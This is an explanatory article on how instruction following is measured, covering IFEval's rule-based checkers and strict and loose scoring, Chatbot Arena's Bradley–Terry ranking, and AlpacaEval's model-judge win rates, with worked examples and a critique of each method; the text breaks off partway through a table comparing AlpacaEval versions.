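# Rule-checked and model-judged tests of instruction following: IFEval, AlpacaEval and their successors

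## What it means to follow an instruction, and three ways to score it

Instruction following is the ability of a language model to do what a written request asks, in the way it asks. Researchers commonly measure it with two kinds of automatic test. One kind uses a short program to check each reply for properties it can count or match, such as a word limit. The best known of these is IFEval, which researchers at Google and Yale University released in November 2023. The other kind uses a second language model to read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. AlpacaEval, from Stanford University, is a typical example. Both kinds produce a percentage for every model, but the two percentages measure different things, as a small invented example shows.

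### One prompt and two replies

Suppose a user types: "Explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old in under 100 words without commas." Two models answer.

The clear reply is 130 words long and contains nine commas. It explains that a plant takes in water through its roots and carbon dioxide through its leaves, and that the green substance in the leaves catches sunlight. The plant uses this energy to make sugar, its food, and gives off oxygen. The reply compares the leaf to a small kitchen. All of it is true, and a child could follow it.

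The empty reply has 60 words and no commas. It describes photosynthesis as an amazing thing that plants do, that matters a great deal to nature, and that scientists have studied for a long time. It doesn't mention light, water, air or sugar, so a child would learn nothing from it.

A checker is a short program that decides whether a reply meets a requirement. Here it only has to split the reply at the spaces, count the pieces, and search for commas. The clear reply fails both tests, while the empty reply passes both. The program doesn't check whether the reply is about photosynthesis, so 60 words about football without a comma would also pass.

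A judge is a language model that grades or compares replies. Given the prompt and both replies, and asked to name the better one, it would probably choose the clear reply, because only that reply explains anything. But the prompt also includes the two limits, so the judge might count the violations heavily. Neither the checker's verdict nor the judge's would be a malfunction, because the checker tests whether a reply kept to the limits, while the judge decides which reply was better overall.

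In this prompt, the word "instruction" covers both a task and constraints. The task is what to produce, an explanation of photosynthesis for a ten-year-old. A constraint is an added requirement on the form or content of the reply, such as using fewer than 100 words or no commas. The boundary is partly a convention. "For a ten-year-old" could also be called a constraint, but it fits better with the task because no short program can test it and it describes what the user wants more than how to format it. Usage in the literature also varies. IFEval uses "verifiable instruction" to mean what is called here a constraint that a checker can test.

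Obeying the constraints is separate from doing the task well, and a user normally wants both. A 90-word explanation without commas would pass the checker and very likely the judge too. The two scores differ only to the extent that models produce replies like the two above, which pass one test and fail the other.

### People, programs and judges

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced IFEval, sorts the existing ways of scoring into three groups: human evaluation, evaluation by a model, and quantitative benchmarks. IFEval, which checks responses with a program, belongs to the third group.

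People can assess everything in the photosynthesis prompt, including whether a child would understand the answer. Zhou and colleagues object that human evaluation is slow and expensive, and that its results are hard to reproduce because they depend on the annotators. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, to compare pairs of replies and check the facts with a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes. At that pace, one person would need between 40 and 67 hours to make the 805 comparisons that AlpacaEval uses for a single model. Even with this care, two experts disagreed on 10 to 20% of the pairs, mostly because the prompt had no single correct answer.

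Programs are fast and return the same verdict every time. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, put the cost of paid model access at nothing for an IFEval run and about $10 for an AlpacaEval run. Zhou and colleagues, who propose a quantitative benchmark, promise drawbacks for all three methods but list none for quantitative benchmarks. Elsewhere they concede that programs can check only some instructions. An instruction such as "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard that a program could apply, and nearly all countable requirements have borderline cases. For instance, whether a response meets a word limit can depend on whether "carbon-dioxide" counts as one word or two.

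Model judges fill that gap, because a language model can read a reply on any subject and assess whether it suits a child. They also cost far less than human judges. But nobody can guarantee that a judge is correct, and Zhou and colleagues warn that one with serious limitations gives misleading results. High agreement with people does not fully resolve this concern. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that judges often reach such agreement by relying on surface features, such as a reply's length or its use of lists.

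### Chatbot Arena as the reference ranking

Researchers usually check an automated test by comparing its ranking of models with one produced by people. The standard choice is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 as a Berkeley research project and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for either reply, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. In 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes.

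Counting each model's wins would not give a fair ranking, because models meet different opponents. The site therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It assigns each language model a strength, and if A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The strengths are estimates, so each has a margin of error. Arena now publishes each model's rank and its "rank spread", the best and worst positions that the margins allow. It treats models whose spreads overlap as tied.

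Dubois and colleagues use this ranking as a "silver standard" because it is the largest public evaluation by people and because users keep bringing new prompts, which makes the test hard to exhaust. They explain that it cannot replace automatic tests because collecting live votes costs too much for developers comparing versions of a model during development. The votes are fairly reliable. In a sample of 160 comparisons, Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary users agreed with experts 73 to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on another. They attribute most of the shortfall to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

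Those overlooked errors are one reason for caution in using the votes as a reference ranking. Another is that Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, typing into a chat window rather than using a model at work. The votes also measure helpfulness but not safety. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the site's own data in *Who Defines "Best"?* to point out that a single overall score hides how differently models behave on different types of prompt.

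Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) make a more serious complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined about two million votes and found that a few developers could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release. Since every score contains some luck, the highest of 27 will tend to overstate the model's strength even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models combined had received less than a third. In their controlled experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, an automatic test that uses prompts from the site. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard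 and so has a stake in the findings, as the paper acknowledges.

The site's operators corroborated the Llama 4 case in April 2025. They stated in a notice, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has marked scores from pre-release testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena still has a commercial interest, however, since it earns its money, according to its *FAQ*, by selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

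*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, so users were growing harder to please. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. This supports using the site to rank models, but not to measure their absolute quality. However, removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first, according to other 2026 work that the paper cites.

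### The style-controlled ranking

Human voters, like model judges, respond to presentation. In August 2024 the site's operators added a second version of the ranking that tries to remove this effect. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The regression that estimates the models' strengths also includes four differences in style between the two replies: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It estimates how much each difference sways a vote, and whatever it attributes to style no longer counts towards a model's strength.

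Length is measured as the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra words matter a good deal between short replies but hardly at all between long ones. In the photosynthesis example, it would be (130 − 60) / (130 + 60), or about 0.37. Length was the dominant style factor. After the correction, the smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

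Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is imperfect because a reply may be longer as a result of being better. The clear reply about photosynthesis needs more words than the empty one because it explains something, and a regression on past votes cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of quality. Liu and colleagues still chose the style-controlled ranking as their reference, to reduce possible biases. They acknowledged that Chatbot Arena is not a true gold standard and said they used it for lack of a better alternative. The operators have since applied the same technique to other biases. In May 2026 they found that votes from a new type of session favoured the reply on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier part of the conversation, and they added a term to the regression for each.

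### Comparing two rankings

Researchers usually report how closely a test matches Chatbot Arena as a Spearman correlation. This number compares the order in which two lists place the same models. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To compute it, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. For n models without ties,

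Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

With four models the divisor is 4 × 15 = 60, so each unit in the sum lowers the correlation by 0.1. Suppose that Chatbot Arena ranks four models in the order A, B, C, D:

| Order on the other test | Sum of d² | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 1.0 |
| B, A, C, D | 2 | 0.8 |
| C, A, D, B | 10 | 0.0 |
| D, C, B, A | 20 | −1.0 |

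Dubois and colleagues preferred this measure to the more familiar Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, because win rates and Arena scores are related by a curve. The disadvantage of ranks is that they don't reflect the size of the gaps between models. Swapping A and B lowers the correlation by 0.2 whether A is far ahead in Chatbot Arena or the two are practically tied. A swap also has less effect in a longer list. Among the 23 models that Liu and colleagues compared, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by only about 0.001.

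### Two kinds of training

Checkers and judges can be used to train a model as well as to test it. In training on verifiable rewards, the model writes replies, a checker passes or fails each one, and reinforcement learning makes replies like the passing ones more likely. If training rewarded only the word limit and the ban on commas, the empty reply about photosynthesis would receive the full reward.

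In preference training, people or model judges choose between replies, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Some methods first train a separate reward model to predict these choices, while others, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected replies. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Style Outweighs Substance* that developers of such methods often use model judges to measure the improvement too, so a judge's preferences can shape both the training and the test.

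## IFEval: instructions that a program can check

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with a task and one to three constraints. Zhou and colleagues selected 25 types of constraint that they considered either easy to verify or common in real applications. Some types are both, such as word limits and output in the JSON data format. Others are easy to verify but rarely needed, such as requiring the letter "o" to appear six times.

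### The 25 types of constraint

The types fall into nine groups. The examples come from the test's own prompts.

| Group | Types | What they require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Include certain words, avoid them, or use a word or letter a set number of times | A rap without the words "Yo", "check" and "peace" |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole reply in one language | The difference between a levee and an embankment, in Korean |
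| Length | 4 | Keep to a number of words, sentences or paragraphs, or start a given paragraph with a given word | A blog post about sleep with at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript, or placeholders in square brackets | A post about an aquarium with at least seven placeholders |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use bullet points, a marked title, highlighted passages, labelled sections or JSON, or choose from fixed answers | A four-section résumé for a professional clown |
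| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering, or give two separate responses | Two names that people call God, separated by six asterisks |
| Letter case | 3 | Write only in capitals, only in lower case, or with a set number of capitalised words | A riddle with at least 15 words in capitals |
| Start and end | 2 | End with an exact phrase, or put the reply in quotation marks | A review of IBM's 1956 chess program in quotation marks |
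| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas | A limerick about writing a limerick |

Most instruction types are templates with blanks to fill in. For the blog post about sleep, the test stores the relation "at least" and the number 400 as settings next to the prompt. The model receives only the prompt. The checker tests the reply against the settings, even if they differ from the prompt's wording.

### How the prompts came about

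Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with building such a test by simply adding constraints to the end of a task like "write an essay". The constraints can clash, for instance when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit used the same phrasing, a model might score well only because it had learned to recognise that phrase.

They therefore worked in four steps. First, they attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each task. Second, they used few-shot prompting (showing a language model a few worked examples) to find illogical prompts, which they removed. Third, they used few-shot prompting again to rephrase each remaining prompt and vary the wording. Finally, they checked and edited the rephrased prompts one by one.

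The finished set contains 834 constraints, or about 1.5 per prompt, according to the totals in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). The constraints vary widely in difficulty. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample reply names John Gamgee, London and 1876 in about ten words. Almost any reply would meet the limit, even if it named the wrong person.

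### Strict and loose checking

Strict checking applies the checker to the reply exactly as the model wrote it. For a reply r and a constraint c,

strict(r, c) = 1 if the checker for c passes r, and 0 otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues found that this rule fails some replies that a person would accept. For example, a model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence after "P.S." in bold. Chat models usually write bold text in markdown, which puts two asterisks on each side of the words. A checker that searches for the exact requested text then misses it because of the asterisks.

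Loose checking tries several versions of the reply. Three clean-ups produce them: deleting the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), and deleting the last line ("Hope it helps."). Each clean-up can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the untouched reply. The constraint counts as met if any version passes:

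loose(r, c) = the largest value of strict(T(r), c) over the eight versions T(r).

Suppose the prompt about photosynthesis requires fewer than 100 words, no commas, and the closing phrase "Any questions?". A model opens with the line "Here is a short explanation for you:". It then explains photosynthesis in 95 words without a comma and puts the closing phrase in bold on its own line. The reply has 7 + 95 + 2 = 104 words.

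| Version of the reply | Fewer than 100 words | No commas | Closing phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Fail (104) | Pass | Fail |
| Bold marks deleted | Fail (104) | Pass | Pass |
| First line deleted | Pass (97) | Pass | Fail |
| Last line deleted | Fail (102) | Pass | Fail |
| Bold marks and first line deleted | Pass (97) | Pass | Pass |
| Bold marks and last line deleted | Fail (102) | Pass | Fail |
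| First and last lines deleted | Pass (95) | Pass | Fail |
| All three deleted | Pass (95) | Pass | Fail |

Strict checking uses only the first row, so the reply counts as meeting one constraint out of three. Loose checking requires only one pass in each column, and every column has one, so the reply counts as meeting all three. This is fair for the closing phrase, which the model did write, but not for the word limit, because the user asked for fewer than 100 words and received 104. Zhou and colleagues warn about this error and treat loose accuracy as a complement to strict accuracy.

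Loose checking tests each constraint separately, so the passes may come from different versions of the reply. If the limit were "fewer than 96 words", only the last two versions would be short enough, and neither contains the closing phrase. The reply would still pass all three constraints, although no single version meets all three.

### Four scores from one set of replies

IFEval reports strict and loose accuracy at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the number of constraints met divided by all 834 constraints. Prompt-level accuracy is the number of prompts with every constraint met divided by all 541 prompts. The reply above fails its prompt under strict checking and passes it under loose checking. Here are its four scores, with those that Zhou and colleagues measured in 2023 for GPT-4 and for PaLM 2 S, a small Google model:

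| | Prompt-level strict | Instruction-level strict | Prompt-level loose | Instruction-level loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply above | 0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Loose checking can never lower a score, since the untouched reply is one of the eight versions. It added only about two points for GPT-4, but the choice between strict and loose checking matters more for other models. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for Brazilian Portuguese built on the same principle as IFEval, with 59 types of constraint and tasks all set around eight classics of Brazilian literature. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.5% under strict checking and 84.0% under loose checking, partly because it often started with a markdown heading, which broke constraints on the first word of the reply.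 The choice also changed the order of some models. Sabiazinho-4, a model specialised in Portuguese, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 87.0% to 86.0% under strict checking but lost by 87.0% to 93.0% under loose checking.

Prompt-level scores are lower than instruction-level scores because missing one constraint fails the whole prompt. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all three in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of its replies. If the failures are not independent, the figure could be as high as 90%, when they all fall in the same replies, or as low as 70%, when no reply contains more than one. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* reports that a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 647 of the 834 IFEval constraints (77.6%) and all the constraints in 380 of the 541 prompts (70.2%). This gap is smaller than in the three-constraint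 example because many IFEval prompts have only one constraint.

Constraints can also interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested 231 pairs of constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always complied when asked only for exactly five bullet points or only for a section headed "Assumptions", but it never satisfied both together, perhaps because the items in the new section added to the bullet count. About 12% of the pairs that a reply could satisfy failed significantly more often than expected from the success rates for each constraint alone.

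Anand and Chattaraj then put up to 20 constraints in one prompt. With a single constraint per prompt, three models each met about 96% of the constraints. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the constraints were combined at random and some combinations were impossible, such as JSON with a markdown heading. Still, a test with at most three constraints per prompt cannot measure how well a model follows a long list of rules.

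### How precise a score is

A score on 541 prompts is also an estimate, because a different set of similar prompts would give a somewhat different result. For a prompt-level score p on n prompts, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a score of 85% on IFEval's 541 prompts, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 541), or about 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. Smaller tests are less precise. For IFBench, a later test of the same kind with 300 prompts, *ComplexIF* (2026) gives an interval of about 5.6 points either way at a score near 45%.

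Published differences are often smaller than this. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, two training methods scored 70.24% and 70.06%, a difference of one prompt. The paper's own method scored 2.22 points higher than the first, or 12 prompts, with a single run per method. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts is more precise than these separate errors imply, because hard prompts tend to be hard for both, but a gain of this size is still weak evidence that the method is better.

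### Hard cases for the word "verifiable"

The bold postscript and the overlong reply are problems with reading replies correctly, but the test itself also has problems. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts by hand and collected complaints from users. They revised 49 of the 541 prompts, about 9%, and repaired a checker.

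One IFEval checker counts how often a character appears. One prompt asks for a tweet with at least four hashtags, which the test treats as at least four "#" signs. The checker's original code accepted only the letters a to z, so it could not test this requirement, even though a program can count "#" signs.

In five prompts, the wording contradicts the checker's settings. One prompt requires the letter "o" to appear at least six times, but the settings require fewer than six, so a response passes only if it disobeys the prompt. Another prompt requires exactly six asterisks between two tables but shows seven in its example.

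Six prompts are impossible to satisfy because they ask the model to repeat the request word for word before answering but also to avoid commas, and the request contains commas. No model could therefore score above 535 out of 541 (98.9%) on the original prompts under strict checking. Loose checking could accidentally make some of these six prompts passable. If the model copies the request on the first line and writes the rest without commas, the full response passes the repetition check, and the response without its first line passes the comma check.

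Most of the 49 revisions are milder. For 29 prompts that require all capitals or all lower case, the checker also requires English, which the prompts didn't mention. Three other prompts required a reply entirely in another language but also required English words, such as a joke in Swahili containing "thursday" and "amalgamation". Dong and colleagues relaxed these three to allow a few foreign words.

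These faults hardly affect a comparison between PaLM 2 S at 43% and GPT-4 at 77%, but they matter more near the top of the scale. A model that scores 96% fails about 22 prompts, and an obedient model, however capable, would fail the five contradictory and six impossible prompts.

### Audits of checkers

To measure how often a checker misjudges ordinary replies, rather than just find faulty prompts, people need to judge the same replies without seeing the checker's verdicts. Bonás and colleagues did this for CAPITU. They sampled 100 verdicts (53 passes and 47 fails) on replies from six models and had one person decide whether each reply met the constraint.

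The person agreed with 92 verdicts, and in all eight disagreements the checker had failed a response that should have passed. Five concerned bullet lists. The prompt asked only for a list, but the checker also required a minimum number of items that the prompt didn't mention. Two came from the Portuguese word "nos", which can be a pronoun meaning "us" or a contraction meaning "in the". The checker for "no first person" counted the contraction as the pronoun. In the last case, the checker's list of connecting words was missing one that the model had used.

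Bonás and colleagues conclude that the published scores are lower bounds and that correcting the checkers would raise most models by one or two points. The direction is plausible, but the sample is small. None of the 53 passing verdicts was wrong, but the true rate of wrongful passes could still be as high as about 5%. About one in six of the 47 failing verdicts was wrong.

Anand and Chattaraj audited 19 of their own checkers against about 500 human labels. Eighteen agreed with every human label, although each had only 15 to 31 labels. The other, which looks for at least two named sources, agreed 80% of the time and was too strict. The audit also found that the checker for "a title of at most ten words" wrongly passed replies because it accepted the line of symbols that opens a block of code as a title. Anand and Chattaraj fixed the bug and rescored the replies.

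These good results came after a round of repairs. In a pilot audit, Anand and Chattaraj decided to ignore cosmetic differences, such as bullet style and capitals in headings, which reversed 8% of the verdicts. So even for simple constraints, the score depends on how programmers define compliance, and two careful programmers could reasonably define it differently.

Letting a language model write the checkers brings similar problems. *CCTU* (2026), a test of how models use software tools under constraints, describes a manual review of such programs. One, meant to check for markdown formatting, required a heading, a list and emphasised text all at once. The corrected version accepts any one of the three. Another checked for JSON but also counted words, so a reply of the wrong length would have lost credit twice.

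In the related field of automatic rewards for training models, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for instance because they don't recognise "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. Programs that test code mostly err by accepting faulty code, because the tests cover too few cases. Gupta and Joshi argue that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. IFEval's checkers resemble the answer-comparing programs as tests of whether a reply meets a constraint, but they resemble the code-testing programs as tests of whether it does what the prompt asked, because they check only part of the request.

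### Scores since 2023

GPT-4's prompt-level strict score was 76.9% in November 2023. Two years later, Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5 using their corrected prompts. The two figures are therefore not exactly comparable, but the original prompts had far too few faults to explain a rise of 19 points. The best open-weight model in their study, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reached 92.1%.

Reported scores remained near this level in 2026. The Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the open-weight Qwen models, lists 95.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, 93.4% for the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 93.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. These gaps are about as large as the sampling error, so they give little reason to prefer one model over another. The top scores in CAPITU are also bunched near the maximum, with GPT-5.2 reaching 98.5% when using extended reasoning.

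Models near the ceiling on IFEval still have room to improve at following instructions. Qwen3.5-27B scores 76.5% on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar types of constraint, and GPT-5 falls to 78.4% on IFEval++, where it must succeed on ten variants of each prompt.

Comparing IFEval scores across papers also requires some care, because papers don't all report the same measure. Dong and colleagues use prompt-level strict accuracy and cite the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as precedents. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) reports the average of all four scores and calls this the standard protocol. For GPT-4 in 2023, that average would be 81.3%, which is 4.4 points above its prompt-level strict score.

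Scores for reasoning models, which write out their working before the answer, also depend on whether the checkers are run on that working. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a common evaluation setup in which they are, so an answer that follows an instruction to avoid commas can fail because the working contains one. The paper instead removes the working and scores only the final answer, and it warns readers not to compare the result with scores from the full text.

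### The objection that the constraints are contrived

The strongest public criticism of IFEval comes from Surge AI (2025), a company that sells data for training and testing models. Surge AI has a stake because it and Meta built a rival test, AdvancedIF, with criteria written by human experts, and it makes the criticism in an article promoting that test.

Surge AI uses the example of an IFEval prompt that asks for a research proposal about how language evolves, with at least 250 words, no commas and no letter "c". The last rule excludes "communication", "change", "lexical" and "syntactic", words that such a proposal would normally need. The checkers don't test whether the proposal makes sense. Surge AI points out that nonsense would pass, and gives as an example a sentence about people talking differently over time and birds migrating. That sentence has only 16 words, but similar nonsense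 would pass if it reached 250 words and followed the other rules.

This criticism contains two claims. One is that IFEval tests requests that people don't make. According to Surge AI, real instructions and those that a Python program can verify have "almost no overlap". Its examples support the claim, because no short program can tell whether a reply keeps a professional tone, or whether three suggested restaurants suit a vegetarian. But the claim is too broad, because Anand and Chattaraj describe a typical instruction to a commercial system as one that requires valid JSON, a word limit, three citations and a fixed tone. A program can check the first two and count the citations. The criticism fits the ban on the letter "c" much better than the length, language and format constraints, which make up a large part of IFEval. Zhou and colleagues themselves planned to bring the prompts closer to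 real use.

The other claim, that the checkers ignore content, is simply correct, and people who build such tests agree. Bonás and colleagues note that a model asked for an 80-word summary of a novel could write "resumo", the Portuguese for "summary", 80 times and receive full marks. They added a safeguard: a judge rates the coherence of each reply from 0 to 1, and the final score is

(2 × share of constraints met + coherence) / 3.

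The repeated word would then earn about 0.67 instead of 1. The safeguard changed little, since all 18 models had average coherence scores above 0.91. This suggests that current models don't normally pass by writing nonsense. The evidence is limited, though, because the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and nobody compared its ratings with human ones. Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be too lenient to detect modest differences in quality.

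Dong and colleagues accept that neither IFEval nor their own extension assesses the task itself, but argue that meeting the constraints is a "necessary prerequisite" for following the whole prompt. For example, a 130-word reply has not fully followed a request for fewer than 100 words, however good the explanation is. If the checker is right, a fail therefore proves that the model did not do everything it was asked, while a pass shows only that it met the constraints.

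This defence works better for low scores than for high ones. PaLM 2 S scored 43%, which means it failed to follow more than half of the prompts in full, allowing for a few responses that the checker wrongly failed. A score of 95% only means that the share of prompts followed in full is at most about 95%, so two models with that score could differ greatly in how well they explain photosynthesis.

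## AlpacaEval: win rates decided by a model judge

No short program can tell a good explanation of photosynthesis from a bad one, so AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge. The judge compares each reply with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score reflects how strongly the judge prefers the tested model's replies.

### From Alpaca to a public leaderboard

Stanford researchers first built AlpacaEval for their own use, as a cheap way to see whether a change had improved a model. In 2023 they were developing Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, and AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which language models stand in for the people who compare replies during preference training. AlpacaEval then became a public leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues report that this exposed weaknesses developers could exploit, above all a preference for long replies.

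The 805 instructions, one of which asks how US states got their names, come from five existing collections. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, win rates on these instructions closely matched win rates on instructions that people had typed into Alpaca's web demo (R² = 0.97). The set is therefore a fair sample of what visitors asked a small model in 2023, but not necessarily of what people ask today. Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group that runs the test, describes the instructions on its results page, the *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, as diverse but mainly simple.

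AlpacaEval has had two versions. Version 1, from May 2023, compared every model with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2, from January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, because the maintainers wanted a harder test and a cheaper judge. Since March 2024 the leaderboard has also shown a length-controlled win rate next to the raw one.

### One comparison, step by step

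Suppose that the tested model wrote the clear reply about photosynthesis, with 130 words and nine commas, and the baseline wrote the empty one, which kept to both limits. Version 2 compares them as follows:

1. The toolkit takes the tested model's new reply and the baseline's stored reply to the same instruction.
2. It puts the two replies in random order, because judges tend to favour a position. The order depends only on the instruction, so every tested model faces the same order on that instruction.
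3. It inserts the instruction and both replies into the judge's prompt, under neutral labels such as "m" and "M", and asks which reply is better.
4. The judge answers with one token, the unit of text that a language model produces in a single step. The toolkit reads the probability that the judge gave to each label, not just the label it chose.
5. The toolkit reverses the shuffle and records the probability for the tested model's reply.

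If the judge gives the clear reply a probability of 0.8, the tested model scores 0.8 for this instruction and the baseline scores 0.2. Version 1 had the judge rank the two replies and recorded only the winner, so the tested model would have scored 1. If the two replies are identical, each model scores 0.5.

### The win rate and its precision

The win rate is the average of these probabilities, in per cent. If f₁ is the judge's probability of preferring model m's reply to baseline b's on the first instruction, f₂ on the second, and so on, then

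win rate(m, b) = 100 × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₈₀₅) / 805.

A version 2 win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's reply, not the share of comparisons that the model wins. Suppose there were only four instructions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The judge prefers the tested model's reply on three of the four, which version 1 would score as 75%. Version 2 gives 55%, because two of the wins were narrow and the loss was clear.

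Dubois and colleagues point out two properties that make the score easy to interpret. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models gives 100% minus the original score. For example, if a model scores 60% against the baseline, the baseline scores 40% against that model. The second property holds because the judge's two probabilities add up to 1, although the two scores can be slightly off if the order of the replies also changes and the judge favours replies in one position.

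As with IFEval, a different set of similar instructions would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 805 probabilities divided by √805. Because the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the standard error is at most 0.5 / √805, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends at most about 3.5 points either way.

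In practice version 2 is a little more precise, because many of its probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences. The paper's own method reached a raw win rate of 47.9% with a standard error of 1.49 points. The standard error at that win rate would have been 1.76 points if the judge had recorded only wins and losses. Ordinary DPO reached 43.9%, and the gap of 4.0 points is just under twice the standard error of the difference if the two errors are treated as independent. The comparison should be somewhat more precise than this calculation suggests, because both models were given the same instructions.

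The standard error covers only the choice of instructions, not the choice of judge, which can matter more. Zhao and colleagues also had Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge replies against the same GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Their method's win rate rose from 47.9% to 59.7%, and its lead over DPO shrank from 4.0 points to 1.5.

### What a win rate does not say

A score of 60% compares a model's replies with another model's. It does not give the share of replies that were good or of instructions that were followed, because the two models share one point per instruction even when both replies are poor. Similarly, a probability of 0.8 measures the strength of the judge's preference for a reply, not how much better the reply is. The probability can be close to 1 even when the difference is small.

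The judge also outputs only a label, without reasons. The toolkit has an optional judge that writes a short explanation before it ranks the replies. In the documentation's example, about the names of US states, the explanation lists the winning reply's bold headings and wider range of examples as strengths. Explanations help a developer see what the judge favors, but with GPT-4 Turbo they raised agreement with people only from 68.1% to 68.6% and more than doubled the time.

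Most importantly for instruction following, the judge does not test each constraint separately. In the photosynthesis example, the tested model earns 0.8 although it broke both limits. The score doesn't show whether the judge missed the violations or noticed them and decided that a useful explanation mattered more. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's win rate whether it keeps to word limits, even if many of the instructions contain them.

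### How the baseline shapes the ranking

Using a fixed baseline saves money because the judge makes fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair of 22 models on 805 instructions would take 231 × 805 = 185,955 comparisons, while using one of the models as the baseline for the other 21 takes only 16,905. Ranking models this way assumes that those that do better against the baseline would also do better against each other.

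The change from version 1 to version 2 shows how much the baseline can matter. These are raw win rates from the AlpacaEval documentation, Dubois and colleagues, and Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software company's guide that reproduces a leaderboard from July 2024:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Claude | 88.4% | 17.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |
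| text-davinci-001 | 15.2% | 2.8% |

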